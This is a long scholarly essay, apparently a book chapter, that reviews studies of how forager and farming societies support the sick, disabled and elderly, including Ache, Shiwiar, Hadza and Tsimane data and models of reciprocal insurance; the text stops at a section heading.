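In practice the giver seldom knows r. *Social Identity and the Formation of Health Insurance Networks* (De Weerdt and Fafchamps, 2010) describes how he might estimate it from how long the illness has lasted. Suppose that in any period a person has a 1% chance of becoming permanently ill and a 20% chance of a passing illness. By the paper's formula, someone who has been ill for one period has about a 5% chance of being permanently ill. The chance rises to about 20% after two consecutive periods, 56% after three, and 86% after four. Help should therefore dwindle as an illness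 continues, and the giver may cut off some people who were about to recover.

Before anyone falls ill, both partners would gladly agree to support each other for life in case of disability, since either might need it. De Weerdt and Fafchamps stress that the problem arises once one of them is disabled, because the other can then expect only to give support, and to receive none from the partnership. Commercial insurers also have an incentive to stop paying, but a policyholder can sue them.

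Old age can leave people unable to repay even if they never have an accident. Fafchamps thinks the old are unlikely to neglect their duties just because they have little time left, since they depend on others' goodwill and their descendants would inherit their bad reputation. He sees a greater danger that the young will abandon the old, who receive more than they give and can no longer punish anyone by withholding help. That may be why many farming and herding societies let elders control land and livestock. Fafchamps writes that old people without children are neglected unless they find somebody truly altruistic.

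### Can a group do what a pair cannot?

Adding a third person changes the calculation. Suppose the two foragers in the example, with δ = 0.99, both feed a disabled companion, and each will stop sharing with the other if the other stops feeding the companion. Each could then lose up to 0.14 a day in utility by feeding the companion and still prefer to continue, because stopping would lose him the average gain of 0.147 a day from insurance. Nearly all the benefit of insurance could therefore go to someone who contributes nothing.

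The weakness is that both able foragers would be better off if they agreed to drop the companion and keep sharing with each other. Fafchamps's worry about the young and the old has the same form, since the young can agree to drop the old and keep insuring each other.

The theory of repeated games therefore allows for both a camp that feeds its disabled members and one that leaves them behind, even if the two have the same climate and prey. Fafchamps considers this range of outcomes an advantage, because solidarity takes so many forms, and he looks to politics and ideas of fairness to explain why a society has one form and not another. But it also means that a camp's treatment of the disabled cannot refute the theory.

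Penalties from outside the exchange could also enforce such a rule. Evans-Pritchard reported that among the Nuer, cattle herders of what is now South Sudan, if someone died suddenly in another person's presence, people treated the failure to help as equivalent to murder. A heavy enough penalty makes any gift worthwhile for the giver, but he then feeds the sick to escape punishment, and somebody else must have a reason to punish him if he refuses.

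### Illness in a Tanzanian village

Nyakatoke is a village of Haya farmers in north-western Tanzania who grow bananas, sweet potatoes, cassava and coffee. In 2000, interviewers visited all 119 households five times and asked about illness and every gift and loan within the village. De Weerdt and Fafchamps used data from 115 of the households to study who gave to whom when someone fell ill. Because they knew who gave and who received each gift, they could compare 6,555 pairs of households.

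If people insure each other only out of self-interest, such records should show them giving less as an illness goes on and using loans when the sums are large. The records should also show the poor giving more on average than they receive, because rich households can get by on their own and will join only if they profit. There should be no support for the permanently disabled.

None of this appeared in the data. Households that reported a serious illness received more gifts, but illness had no effect on new loans. On balance, gifts went from richer households to poorer ones. Households received more than others if a member could not look after themselves because of old age or a physical or mental disability. Relatives made up 6% of pairs but accounted for 34% of gifts and 43% of their value.

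The evidence on long illness is weaker than that on disability. De Weerdt and Fafchamps found no reliable drop in gifts when an illness continued from one visit to the next, two to three months later. In one of their main comparisons, repeated illness reduced the response by about a tenth, but the margin of error was so wide that the true reduction could have been anywhere from zero to 100 percent. One year of data from one village was not enough to rule out a decline.

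For disability, the overall effect was large compared with its margin of error. The estimated response was about seven times as strong between relatives as between other households, though the difference was just short of statistical significance. De Weerdt and Fafchamps acknowledge that households may also have reported illness mainly when somebody had helped them. Reports of disability were less open to this bias because they came from the list of household members, not the questions about recent illness.

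On average, a household received about 2.90 dollars in gifts from the village between visits, while a serious illness cost about 6 dollars in medical care. Nyakatoke also had insurance groups with written membership lists and fixed payments. These mainly covered funerals and hospital stays, which everyone can verify and which come to an end. The formal groups thus covered the kinds of need that people can insure under the models, while disabled people depended on looser ties.

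Studies elsewhere have found less protection against lasting illness. In Indonesia, Paul Gertler and Jonathan Gruber measured illness by changes in people's physical ability to carry out everyday tasks. *Insuring Consumption Against Illness* (2002) reported that families protected their consumption very imperfectly when someone became seriously ill. In the United States, John Cochrane found in 1991 that he could not reject full insurance for illnesses of less than 100 days, but could for longer ones. We would expect both results under the recovery condition, but also if kind but poor neighbours ran out of money, since long and severe illnesses cost more. Data on a sick family's spending do not show whether others stopped helping, or why.

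The Tanzanian gifts to disabled people's households are harder to explain with a purely self-interested model, which can account for little or no help for chronic need but not for steady help in one direction. The model could still explain the gifts if they are eventually repaid, since a household with a disabled member usually has able members too. De Weerdt and Fafchamps allowed for the number of adults in each household, but they did not follow individual gifts to see whether the household gave anything in return years later.

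They prefer to add a term to the participation constraint for the satisfaction that a giver gets from helping a particular person, and they expect it to be larger for closer relatives. The condition becomes

K ≤ δG/(1 − δ) + A,

where A is that satisfaction. When the partner will never recover and G is no longer positive, A has to cover both today's cost and the costs still to come. It can do so if the giver cares enough. De Weerdt and Fafchamps cannot tell whether affection, upbringing or custom lies behind A, and they call all of these altruism.

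## 1996 to 2004: food for the sick and injured

A hunter can try again the day after an unsuccessful hunt, but not if a badly infected foot keeps him at home. Skill makes runs of bad luck rarer and does little to prevent snakebite or fever. This may help explain why the best Ache hunters gave away more food than they received. If their neighbours fed them when they were ill or injured, sharing may have insured them against hunger.

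### The worst credit risk

In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1996) argued that our foraging ancestors faced the same difficulty as people seeking bank loans. A banker has limited money to lend and must make a profit overall, so he tends to refuse the most desperate borrowers, who are the least likely to repay. Among foragers, a woman who was ill or starving needed help more than ever, but her condition also made her less likely to repay it. Anyone who fed her gave up food and time that could have gone to a healthier partner.

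Models of reciprocal altruism had concentrated on cheats, who can repay but don't. Tooby and Cosmides added that a giver must also judge whether the partner will be able to repay, and whether another partnership would bring more. By this reasoning, a man with a broken back is a poor risk even if he is honest.

Some kinds of trouble make a person a better investment. Holding out a branch to someone who is drowning takes almost no effort, restores a partner completely, and helps that person far more than the same effort would help someone safe on the bank. Nursing a person through months of dangerous illness takes a great deal of effort, and the patient may die anyway. The investment is also lost if the person leaves the group, suffers a lasting fall in social standing or becomes permanently disabled. Natural selection might then favour what Tooby and Cosmides call "hardhearted abandonment".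 Their reasoning is different from that of the repeated game but leads to much the same recovery condition, in which a self-interested giver keeps feeding a sick partner only if recovery is likely enough.

### Becoming hard to replace

If selection favoured deserting people in their worst crises, it should also have favoured anything that kept a person from being deserted. Tooby and Cosmides thought the best protection was to be hard to replace. A potential helper's stake in someone depends on how much worse off he would be without that person, which can differ greatly from how much that person gives him.

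Suppose a man has two friends. One is a gatherer whose food is worth 10 units a day to him, but if she died, other gatherers would make up 9 of them. The other brings him 4 units a day by trading with a neighbouring people whose language she speaks, which nobody else in camp can do. He would lose 1 unit a day if the gatherer died and 4 if the interpreter died, so he should go to four times as much trouble to save the interpreter, although the gatherer gives him more.

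Tooby and Cosmides derived seven predictions from this. People should want others to value them as individuals, notice which of their abilities others cannot easily find elsewhere, cultivate those abilities, and try to convince others that they have them. They should join groups where their abilities are scarce, avoid groups where they are common, and resent newcomers who offer the same abilities. They should also put effort into skills at which they are better than their neighbours, even if they are not very good at them.

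They knew of no experiments on these traits and relied on everyday observations, such as people's use of "irreplaceable" as praise. This is weak evidence, because people have other reasons to want recognition and resent rivals. A good reputation also attracts mates and allies, and a newcomer with the same skill can take them away.

The idea works best in a small group, where it is fairly easy to be the only person who can do something. But if the whole camp depends on one healer and she falls ill, each person would rather someone else brought her food, even though everyone would lose if she died. A close friend is less able to wait for others to act, which may be why Tooby and Cosmides put so much weight on friendship. They argued that people have time for only a few close friends, and that having one person who cares deeply whether you live is valuable in itself. Because she cares about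 you, her welfare matters to you and you have a reason to help her, so the attachment can grow on both sides from a small beginning.

A specialised role can also protect someone whose injury never heals, but only if they can still fill it. A lame man can make arrows or interpret, just as the blind Ju/'hoansi elders could still take part in healing rituals, but a hunter who loses the use of his legs can no longer hunt. Others have more to gain from the recovery of a hunter who is hard to replace, but that doesn't help him if he will never recover.

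### Days lost to illness

The value of this protection depends on how often foragers could not work. Sugiyama and his colleague Chacon published figures for the Yora of Peru in 2000, but later writers quote their result for men differently. Gurven and colleagues give it as 8% of days for adult men, and *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population* gives it as 11%. In *Implications of Pathology Risk and Disability Care for Human Life History Evolution*, Sugiyama (2001) summarises his own data as 10% for male heads of household and about 5% for everyone. The difference between heads of household and all adult men may explain part of the discrepancy. The percentages for men amount to between 29 and 40 days a year. One hunter missed more than a month of hunting because of an infected arm.

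Among the Machiguenga, also of Peru, each person lost about three weeks of work a year to cuts from a bamboo-like cane alone. Ache adults at Arroyo Bandera were sick on roughly 6.5% of days over three months. Efe men and women in the Congo forest complained of an ailment on more than a fifth of days, and the anthropologist who studied them thought that an Efe man with a job in the United States would "call in sick approximately one day per week". A man may complain and still go hunting, so the Efe figure probably overstates the days lost.

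Sugiyama estimated that a long injury to an average Yora hunter cut the protein that each person in the village ate by 18%, and that an injury to the best hunter would cut it by 37%. If the other hunters did not make up the difference, everyone who ate from the best hunter's kills had a strong interest in his recovery, whether or not they felt any gratitude. By the same reasoning, they had less interest in the recovery of an average hunter, and very little in that of someone who brought in no food.

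### Scars and lost weeks among the Shiwiar

Shiwiar hunters in Ecuador rarely come home without game, which makes it easier to separate the effects of illness from those of bad luck. Sugiyama examined 39 people aged 3 to 50 from foot to head for scars and healed fractures. He asked how and when each injury had happened, and then about past illnesses. He also included a man whose near-fatal snakebite he already knew about from interviews. In total, he recorded 678 injuries and illnesses among the 40 people.

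Most of these injuries were minor. Among the 456 that happened before the person had children, the most common causes were vampire bats (98 cases), machetes (75), thorns, branches and other plants (70) and insects (60). Industrial products such as machetes, axes and shotguns caused far fewer injuries than everything else, so most of the danger did not come from contact with outsiders. The true total was higher than 678 because older people had so many marks on their skin that Sugiyama could record only the worst or most recent.

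In one of the villages he also asked 17 people how long each episode had disabled them, and checked their answers with others who had been there. He counted people as disabled when they could not leave the house to forage or work in a garden. Of 215 episodes, 86 disabled someone for at least a day.

| Length of disability | Episodes (of 215) | People with at least one such episode (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
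| A week or longer | 66 (31%) | 16 |
| Two weeks or longer | 51 (24%) | 15 |
| About a month or longer | 28 (13%) | 11 |

Long episodes were a small share of the total, but most people had been through one. Infections and bites caused 18 of the 28 that lasted about a month or longer. Snakebite was the worst cause, with eight bites leading to 502 days of disability. Sugiyama assumed that someone who could not get food for about thirty days would probably die if nobody else provided it. On that assumption, 11 of the 17 people (65%) would have died before he arrived.

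Hillard Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2000 that humans have long childhoods because hunting and other difficult ways of getting food take years to learn. But a longer childhood also gives disease and accidents more time to kill people before they have children, so natural selection could favor it only if others kept sick children alive. Nine of the 17 people had been disabled for about a month or longer before they had children. In *Patterns of Shiwiar Health Insults Indicate That Provisioning during Health Crises Reduces Juvenile Mortality*, Sugiyama (2004) therefore concluded that about half would probably have died young without extended help.

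This overstates what illness added. A healthy five-year-old would also die if nobody fed him for a month, and parents who already feed a child need little extra food when the child falls ill. The added burden is carrying, washing, watching and fetching, and the other work they leave undone. The thirty-day test is more informative about adults, who would otherwise have been feeding themselves.

Sugiyama also counted the descendants of the 17 people, who had 54 children and 28 grandchildren. Of these, 46 children and 27 grandchildren were born after a parent or grandparent in the sample had survived such an episode. Three of the survivors were parents or grandparents of 45% of the village residents in the sample. Much can therefore depend on feeding one sick person, but these counts don't measure how much smaller the population would have been without care, since the survivors' partners might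 have had children with others.

A much more serious limitation is that Sugiyama could examine only living people. Shiwiar who had needed a month of food and received none had died, so he could not examine their scars. If neighbours had abandoned half of the people who needed long care, the survivors would have looked much the same. He knew that only life tables could show how much care reduced deaths, and he called for them. The study establishes that long care was common, but not how often people refused to give it.

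He also did not record who had brought the food. Shiwiar villagers are closely related to most of the people they meet each day, so kin selection could account for much of the care. Feeding a sick or injured person was less of a burden for them than it would be for a hunting band, because Shiwiar women plant more manioc than their households need.

### Who fed the sick at Arroyo Bandera

In 1998, Gurven and colleagues studied whether generous people get more help when they are ill. They asked the sick among the Ache at Arroyo Bandera which people had fed them. Their title, *It's a Wonderful Life*, comes from the 1946 film in which a man who has always put others first loses everything and the whole town rescues him. They predicted that among equally productive people, the more generous would receive more food when ill, and that among equally generous people, the more productive would.

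Interviewers asked 50 adults about the last time they had been "so hurt that they had to stay in bed". Eleven said this had not happened recently. The other 39 each described one episode. Of these episodes, 61% were illnesses such as fevers and stomach pains, 26% were injuries and 13% were recent births. The median episode lasted 3.5 days. On average, 2.4 people had brought the patient food, 1.7 of them from outside the patient's household, and the patient had received 3.3 items, 0.7 of them meat. Meat made up 29% of the items, compared with about 10% of the usual diet. This suggests that people chose better food for the sick, but the diet figure is a share of weight rather than of items, so the two are not strictly comparable.

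The team compared these answers with how the same adults had produced and shared food during the study. They sorted people into four types by whether they were productive and whether they were generous. Productive people were in the top quarter of producers, and generous people gave away more than 87% of what they produced, which was the median share.

| Type | The team's name | People | Average share kept | Average amount given away |
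|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productive, generous | Philanthropic | 7 | 4.8% | 68.8 kg |
| Less productive, generous | Means-well | 12 | 5.5% | 10.1 kg |
| Productive, less generous | Greedy | 3 | 15.2% | 42.8 kg |
| Less productive, less generous | Ne'er-do-well | 17 | 31.0% | 3.8 kg |

The share of their food that people gave away predicted the help they received better than the amount they produced did. Productive people got little more help than others. At each level of production, the more generous type received more food from more people. The "greedy" had given away four times as many kilograms as the "means-well", but when ill they received less food than either the "means-well" or the "ne'er-do-wells".

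Sugiyama and Chacon had instead predicted that the best hunters would be the most likely to receive help, because they are the hardest to replace. They also thought, however, that people value a dependable helper of ordinary skill. Gurven's team inferred that the Ache judged generosity by how much people gave relative to what they could give. If so, someone with little ability could gain nearly as much security as a good hunter by giving away most of a small harvest.

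The "greedy" kept only about 15% of what they produced, and others ate the rest. They narrowly missed the generous category, so the label is harsh. The measure of generosity may also include food that people gave to their own spouses and children. The median household gave only about half of its production to other households, and a parent with a large family might count as generous for feeding them. When the team measured generosity by how many other households a family fed at each distribution, generous families again received food from more people. The total number of households a family fed over the whole study mattered less.

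Men received food from an average of 2.8 people, and women from 1.9. Men under 35 received the most, 4.9 items from 3.4 people, and women over 35 received the least, 2.3 items from 1.7 people. Gurven's team noted that this order matches the groups' standing on Ache reservations. It also matches how many productive years each group had left, as expected if sharing works as insurance. The team wrote that older women also received the least meat, but their table shows 0.83 meat items for older women and 0.42 for older men. There were probably only six older women, since the printed group sizes add up only if the table swapped the figures for men and women.

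### What the model requires

Gurven and colleagues built a simulation to test whether help during illness could make up for years of giving food away. It follows 20 people for 50 periods, with five people in each of four types, which differ in productivity and generosity. Productive people obtain 10 units of food per period and the others 5. Generous people give away 75% of their food and the rest give away 25%, divided equally among everyone else. In each period, each person has a fixed chance of falling ill and producing nothing. A generous person who falls ill gets an extra gift from every healthy generous person, half as much from every healthy "greedy" person (productive but not generous), and nothing extra from the "ne'er-do-wells" (neither productive nor generous). Patients who have not been generous get only the ordinary portions.

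The table gives the total value of each type's food relative to the type that did best.

| Chance of illness per period | Gift from each generous helper | Philanthropic | Greedy | Means-well | Ne'er-do-well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 unit | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 10% | 2 units | 0.97 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 1 unit | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 2 units | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
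| 30% | 1 unit | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

In the simulations, generosity is an advantage if illness is common or the gifts are large. If illness strikes in one period out of ten and each gift is a single unit, the "greedy" do best by a wide margin. The Ache were sick on about 6.5% of days, so if a period is a day, illness was rarer among them than in any of the simulations.

The results depend heavily on how the team valued food. They used an S-shaped curve,

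V = 100/(1 + 1499e^(−x/2)),

where x is the number of units a person eats in a period. On this curve 5 units are worth less than 1, 10 units are worth 9, 15 units 55 and 20 units 94. When everyone is well, a productive and generous person eats about 6 units, which are worth 1.4. If that person falls ill while the rest are well, and generous helpers give 1 unit each, fourteen people bring something and the patient eats about 15 units, worth 55. A generous person in the model therefore does about forty times better on a sick day than on a healthy one. The curve allows for food to be more valuable to the sick, but it applies equally to the healthy, who get almost nothing from their ordinary meals. The average Ache patient named 2.4 givers, not fourteen.

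Helpers in the simulation give automatically, but the team also asked when a helper would gain by giving. Suppose that n productive people are injured and each helper gives each of them c units. If the healthy produce X units in total in a group of N people, and a recovered person produces H and shares a fraction s of it, a helper gains if

V(X/N − nc) + V((X + nsH)/N) > 2V(X/N).

The left-hand side is the value of one period in which the helper gives plus one period in which he eats from the recovered people's food. The right-hand side is the value of two periods in which he does neither. With the simulation's numbers, a helper who gives one patient 1 unit gets back 0.375 units in each period after the patient recovers, so he needs three healthy periods to get back at least as much food as he gave. He also gains only if the patient would not have recovered without his gift. Otherwise he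 does better to let someone else provide it. The team accepted that this condition alone cannot guarantee that any particular person will help.

The team also concluded from this condition that patients are unlikely to receive help when it does not improve their state, as in a terminal illness. In the model, this holds even for patients with a reputation for generosity.

### Weaknesses of the Ache evidence

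The interviews relied on memory. The median episode had happened 30 days earlier, but one had happened 14 years earlier. Gurven's team had measured generosity only between January and May 1998, so for that episode they used a person's recent behaviour to explain help from long before. Patients may also remember gifts from friends better than gifts from people they dislike, and generous people may have more friends.

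Cause and effect could run the other way. People who expect to be ill may give more to be sure of help, and those who have just received help may feel they should give. The team found no clear change in how much people kept before and after an illness during the study, but it had few episodes to compare. A third factor could also explain the pattern, since someone with many relatives living nearby would probably give more food away and receive more when ill. The team's regressions controlled for the length of the illness but not for kinship or the distance between houses, which Gurven later found to account for part of the repayment at the same settlement.

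The finding about the "greedy" is based on three people, one of whom might have had just a cold and needed no help. The broader contrast, between the 19 generous people and the 20 others, is more reliable. It held for several measures of help, though these overlap because a patient with more givers will usually receive more food.

People who were ill for longer also received food from more givers, but this correlation (0.58) was entirely due to two people, one ill for two months and the other for four years. Each reported food from nine people and had given away a large share of their production. The apparent effect of generosity shrank when the team allowed for the length of the illness. Leaving the two people out reduced the difference between generous and less generous patients but did not eliminate it. The team kept both in the main analysis because nobody could say how a stingy person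 would have fared in so long an illness.

### Two people who were ill for a long time

Of the cases in these studies, the patient who was ill for four years comes closest to chronic need. Nine people gave this patient food, nearly four times the average, so the neighbours did not simply abandon the patient. But no patient in the study listed more than 11 items of food, which cannot be everything this patient received over four years. The list also doesn't show whether people were still bringing food in the fourth year or had mostly stopped after the first month. The patient had been generous before the illness, and had evidently recovered enough to be sharing food again in 1998.

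A Shiwiar snakebite victim was disabled for a year and left with a permanently damaged foot. The victim limped and could no longer carry heavy loads, fell large trees or chase game behind dogs. Somebody must have provided food for most of that year, quite possibly without knowing how well the victim would recover. Afterwards the victim could still do some work and so give something back.

Apart from cases like these, nearly all the episodes were short. Most of the Ache ones lasted days, and 187 of the 215 Shiwiar episodes lasted less than a month. They fit insurance for transient need well, since the patients were soon producing again and the Ache who had shared most got the most help. They provide very little evidence about chronic need. The interviews at Arroyo Bandera covered adults who had recovered, or at least had a recent record of producing food, and the team sorted them by the share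 of that food they gave away, so none of the four types describes an adult who had never been able to produce any.

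## 1998 to 2022: what older foragers produce and know

Few adults go through life without producing food, but every group has old people. Hadza women past menopause spent about 37 hours a week getting food, compared with 28 hours for women of childbearing age and 29 for married men. These figures suggest that Fafchamps was wrong about many old people when he described the old as receiving more than they give. Where he was right, insurance explains their support no better than it explains support for the disabled.

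These figures come from *Hadza Women's Time Allocation, Offspring Provisioning* (Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones, 1997). Between September 1985 and July 1986, two of the researchers walked through Hadza camps about 1,700 times and noted what each person was doing. The older women spent most of their extra time digging tubers. There were only nine of them, so one unusually energetic woman could have raised the average.

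### The grandmother hypothesis

Hadza children as young as five sometimes get half their own food. But they dig up deep tubers, a year-round staple, far more slowly than adults. Their mothers therefore have to feed them after weaning, which no other female primate regularly does. Feeding them becomes harder when another baby is born, because producing milk uses about 600 calories a day and a baby gets in the way of digging.

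Hawkes's team thought that older women made up the difference, and compared the time women spent foraging with changes in children's weight. Mothers foraged more as their babies grew, while the older women who helped them foraged less (a correlation of −0.77 between the older women's foraging time and the baby's age). A mother's foraging time accounted for 46% of the variation in her children's weight changes when she was not nursing, but only 13% when she was. During nursing, the older woman's foraging accounted for about 26% of the variation, with the mother's and the child's own foraging held constant.

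The result for the older women depends on how the analysis treats the seasons. Two of the seven seasons accounted for 81% of the variation in the children's weight changes, and when those two were held constant, the older women's foraging had no detectable effect. Hawkes and colleagues replied that women's longer hours may explain why the good season was good. If so, holding the season constant removes the effect they were looking for. That is possible, but berries also ripened in the good season, and children might have gained weight whoever picked them. The team weighed everyone on a bathroom scale for the first few months.

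Seasonal changes in weight also show that sharing meat did little for small children. They lost weight in the late dry season, when hunters obtained 27 large animals in 47 days, and gained weight in the next season, when the men killed one impala in 18 days.

The team used "grandmother" for any older woman who regularly fed and looked after a younger woman's children. Every nursing woman in the sample had such a helper. Of the eight helpers, two were helping their daughters, two their sons' wives, two their nieces, one a granddaughter and one a more distant relative. One older woman, who had no children, usually had no nursing relative to help, and her three sisters were busy with their own descendants.

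Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues proposed in *Grandmothering, menopause, and the evolution of human life histories* (1998) that help of this kind explains why women live so long after menopause. Women and female apes both stay fertile for less than thirty years, and women stop at about the same age as apes. But the longest-lived apes die at about 50, while the longest-lived humans reach about 100. On this view, the long life after menopause needs a special explanation, rather than the timing of menopause.

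The argument is that our ancestors came to rely on foods that adults could extract and small children could not. Mothers then had to keep feeding their children after weaning, a job somebody else could do. An older woman who fed her grandchildren let her daughter wean sooner and have the next baby earlier. Women who aged more slowly could help for longer and left more grandchildren, so natural selection lengthened life. Kim, Coxworth and Hawkes (2012) simulated this process in *Increased longevity evolves from grandmothering*, and lifespans like those of chimpanzees lengthened into the human range. The simulation shows that the argument is coherent, but not that evolution took this course.

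Hill and Hurtado had tested a version of the idea on Ache family histories from 1890 to 1970. Adults with a living mother past menopause had more children, and children with a living grandmother survived better, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Hawkes's team replied that Ache men supplied more than 85% of the calories, so a missing grandmother mattered less than among the Hadza. They also argued that a woman without a mother could get help from an aunt. The second argument makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because a fair test would need mothers with no older helper, and the Hadza sample had none. *Demography of grandmothering*, a study of the Agta, notes that evidence linking grandmothers to better outcomes for mothers and children is inconsistent.

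### Long learning

Kaplan, Hill and colleagues (2000), in *A Theory of Human Life History Evolution*, explained both long childhoods and long lives by the years it takes to learn to get food. People produce little while they learn and make up for it with higher production as adults. A longer life gives them more years to use the skill, so in this account long childhood, long life and high intelligence evolved together. Kaplan and Robson (2002), in *The emergence of humans*, applied the same reasoning to the brain, which takes a lot of resources early in life and brings its benefits later.

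Both theories expect older people to feed younger ones, but they disagree about who matters most. In Hawkes's account, women who dig tubers do. Kaplan's team gave men a large role. Hagen (2026), in *Menopause Averted a Midlife Energetic Crisis*, cites the team's finding that Tsimane grandfathers provide more calories to grandchildren than grandmothers do.

Later evidence on skill only partly fits the learning theory. Kaplan's team put the peak of men's production at about 35 to 40. Hagen reports that Koster and colleagues (2020) analysed about 23,000 hunting records from more than 1,800 people in 40 places. They found that hunting skill rose faster than the theory supposed, peaked in the early thirties and changed less afterwards. Schniter and colleagues found that Tsimane had acquired most of their skills by 20, although their ratings of themselves and each other as highly proficient at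 getting food kept rising into their forties. Researchers who followed Hadza children on foraging trips found that the children often got more calories in a day than an adult needs.

So a childhood of twenty years probably isn't all training. Given the flat curve, a man of 50 who still hunts may do it nearly as well as a man of 32. But hunting records include only men who hunt. If men stop hunting when their backs or eyes fail, those who remain will look skilled at any age.

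Hagen's own simulation tested whether a population could feed itself if women went on having children into old age. It ran thousands of combinations of how much food a husband, wife and children produce and need, within the range known for living foragers. If the wife has a baby every three years until she is 38, the family runs a food deficit until she is about 45 and a surplus after that. If she has babies until she is 60, the surplus doesn't begin until she is about 68, too late to help the couple's grown children through their own lean years. In that case the family falls short by about 500 calories a day, averaged over the couple's lives.

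Hagen takes this as support for both theories, since both depend on older adults having food to spare. The simulation partly assumes this surplus. Its formulas give a 70-year-old about 78% of the productivity of earlier adulthood, before accounting for any weight loss. That may be fair for gardening or gathering, but it is too generous for hunting.

### Food and need by age among the Tsimane

A net producer obtains more food than they eat. In foraging and mixed economies, people generally become net producers in their late teens, or a little sooner where children can do farm work. It is harder to say when they stop, because few studies include many old people. The fullest record is for the Tsimane. From 2005 to 2009, interviewers asked families in 11 villages once or twice a week what each member had produced over the previous two days. The interviews covered 1,245 people for an average of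 93 days each.

The average Tsimane adult has a food surplus from the late teens into the seventies, but many families do not. Gurven and colleagues estimated that 53% of 195 families produced less than they needed. They calculated that at least a fifth of families would run short without sharing, whatever the parents' age or number of children. About half of Ache families and 11 of 19 Hiwi families also ate more than they produced.

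The surplus that families have once the parents are past 40 changes how natural selection acts on ageing. In the standard theory, which goes back to Hamilton, a gene that kills people at 55 does little harm to its own spread, because women of 55 have no more children. If people of that age feed their grandchildren, however, their deaths cost descendants. Gurven's team measured the difference by comparing two quantities. One is reproductive value, the number of children a person of a given age can still expect to have. The other replaces births with food:

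V(x) = Σ (lₐ/lₓ) pₐ, summed over every age a from x onwards,

where lₐ/lₓ is the chance that a person aged x will live to age a, and pₐ is the average number of calories people produce at that age. V(x) is therefore all the food that a person of age x can still expect to produce.

Reproductive value falls to nearly zero by 45. Expected future food, V(x), is still 57% of its peak at that age and 24% at 60, and it reaches zero only at about 80. These percentages overstate what relatives stand to lose, since V(x) includes the food the old person will eat. The Tsimane also grow crops, and Gurven's team thought this let them keep producing later in life than foragers can.

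The age profile doesn't show who eats the surplus. According to *Productivity loss associated with functional disability in a contemporary small-scale subsistence population*, which draws partly on work by Paul Hooper and colleagues (2015), kinship and relative need largely determine how much food passes between Tsimane and in which direction. That would send food mainly from older couples to their children's young families.

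Older Tsimane also take in children. Of 671 people whom Gurven's team interviewed, 111 had lost a parent before they were 18, and about a fifth of the homes where these children then lived belonged to grandparents. Another 17 had lived apart from their parents for other reasons, nearly always divorce, and 16 of them had lived with grandparents. The children who left home stayed away for an average of 11 years, so caring for them is a large contribution that a count of calories doesn't include.

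### What ageing bodies give up

The average Tsimane hunt lasts more than eight hours and covers 18 kilometres, often with a carcass to carry home. Physical strength peaks in the twenties and falls to about 60% of that peak by age 70. To find out how this decline affects work, researchers in the productivity study took chest scans of 493 Tsimane aged 40 and over and asked which kinds of work they had given up for good. The table combines the study's figures for people with and without broken vertebrae.

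| Age | Men who no longer hunt | Men who no longer fell trees | Women who no longer weave | People who cannot walk all day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40–49 | 2% | 5% | 0% | 26% |
| 50–59 | 15% | 17% | 7% | 39% |
| 60–69 | 35% | 58% | 26% | 70% |
| 70 and over | 79% | 89% | 58% | 89% |

The last row covers only 28 men and 26 women, except in the column on walking, but the order in which people stop is still fairly clear. They lose the ability to walk all day first, then men give up felling trees and hunting, and weaving lasts longest.

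The scans found broken vertebrae in 36% of the men and 19% of the women, and many of the people with fractures were not old. Of the men with a fracture, 38% had stopped hunting, compared with 13% of the others. After adjusting for age, the odds of having stopped were about seven times higher for men with a fracture. But women with fractures were not reliably more likely to have given up weaving.

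The team estimated the loss in food by multiplying men's average hunting production at each age by the chance that a man with or without a fracture still hunts. The gap is widest at age 61, when a man with a fracture gets about 526 calories a day from hunting and a man without one gets about 1,007. The difference of 481 calories is 19% of what a man of that age eats, and to replace it he would have to fish for 125 minutes a day instead of 49. This loss comes at an age when Tsimane have close to their largest number of dependent children and grandchildren.

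These are estimates for an average man, because nobody weighed the food that individual men with broken backs produced. The average presumably includes men who had already given up hunting, in which case the true loss is larger. The scans could not show when the fractures happened, so some men may have stopped hunting before they grew frail. The team thought this less likely, partly because, among men who had given up hunting, those with fractures more often gave their hips as the reason, although they were younger on average.

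An injured man of 61 can still fish, harvest crops and mind grandchildren, and a camp of hunters could cope with his loss by dividing up the work. Men over 70 who can neither hunt nor fell trees, and women who can no longer see to weave, are less able to contribute.

### What old people know

Many anthropologists would answer that old people continue to earn their support through what they know. According to the productivity study, younger Tsimane regularly consult the old about hunting places, family histories, proper conduct and healing. The study also reports that mental ability holds up well throughout adulthood, in people with and without schooling, so old Tsimane can probably give good advice. But the evidence on how much food or how many lives their advice saves differs from one kind of knowledge to the next.

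Toolmaking is the easiest to check. In the table, 42% of women over 70 still wove bags and mats, while a smaller share of men that age still hunted. For men, the study covered only hunting, felling trees and walking, so it doesn't show whether old men kept making bows and arrows for younger hunters. It also recorded only whether a woman still wove, not how much she made or who used it.

Older Tsimane seem to do less of the healing than their reputation suggests. Gurven's team interviewed 508 adults who had recently been too ill to get out of bed and asked who had helped them. Somebody had provided medicinal plants in 39% of cases, usually the patient's husband or wife. Parents did so in 2% of cases and grandparents in only one case. These figures may understate the role of older people, since most adults have no living grandparents and an old healer might have told the spouse which plant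 to pick. Still, many Tsimane of working age seem to know enough about plants to treat each other.

Mediation is better documented. Tsimane who had been in a serious quarrel in the past year said that someone had stepped in to help in about half of the cases. Older adults were regularly among the people named, as they were among those who gave food after an illness or a failed crop. Gurven's team corrected these counts for the number of people in each age group, so older adults' numbers alone do not explain the result. The counts do not measure success, because a quarrel that an elder settles looks the same in an interview as one that cools by itself.

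The hardest claim to test is that only the oldest people remember where the group found food or water in a rare disaster, such as a drought forty years ago, and that this memory may save everyone. This is reasonable and would explain why a group might feed someone who has been useless for years. But to test it, an observer would have to be there during such a drought and compare groups with and without old people. The Tsimane suffered massive crop losses from floods in three years of a single decade, so any adult could remember one. They also protect themselves in ways that everyone knows, by planting extra and scattering their fields.

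Knowledge is also hard to bargain with. Once an old man has told his sons where the water is, he cannot stop them from using it and has no more to offer about it. An old healer with manual skill, or a mediator whom both sides trust, remains useful for longer.

### The frail old and their claim on others

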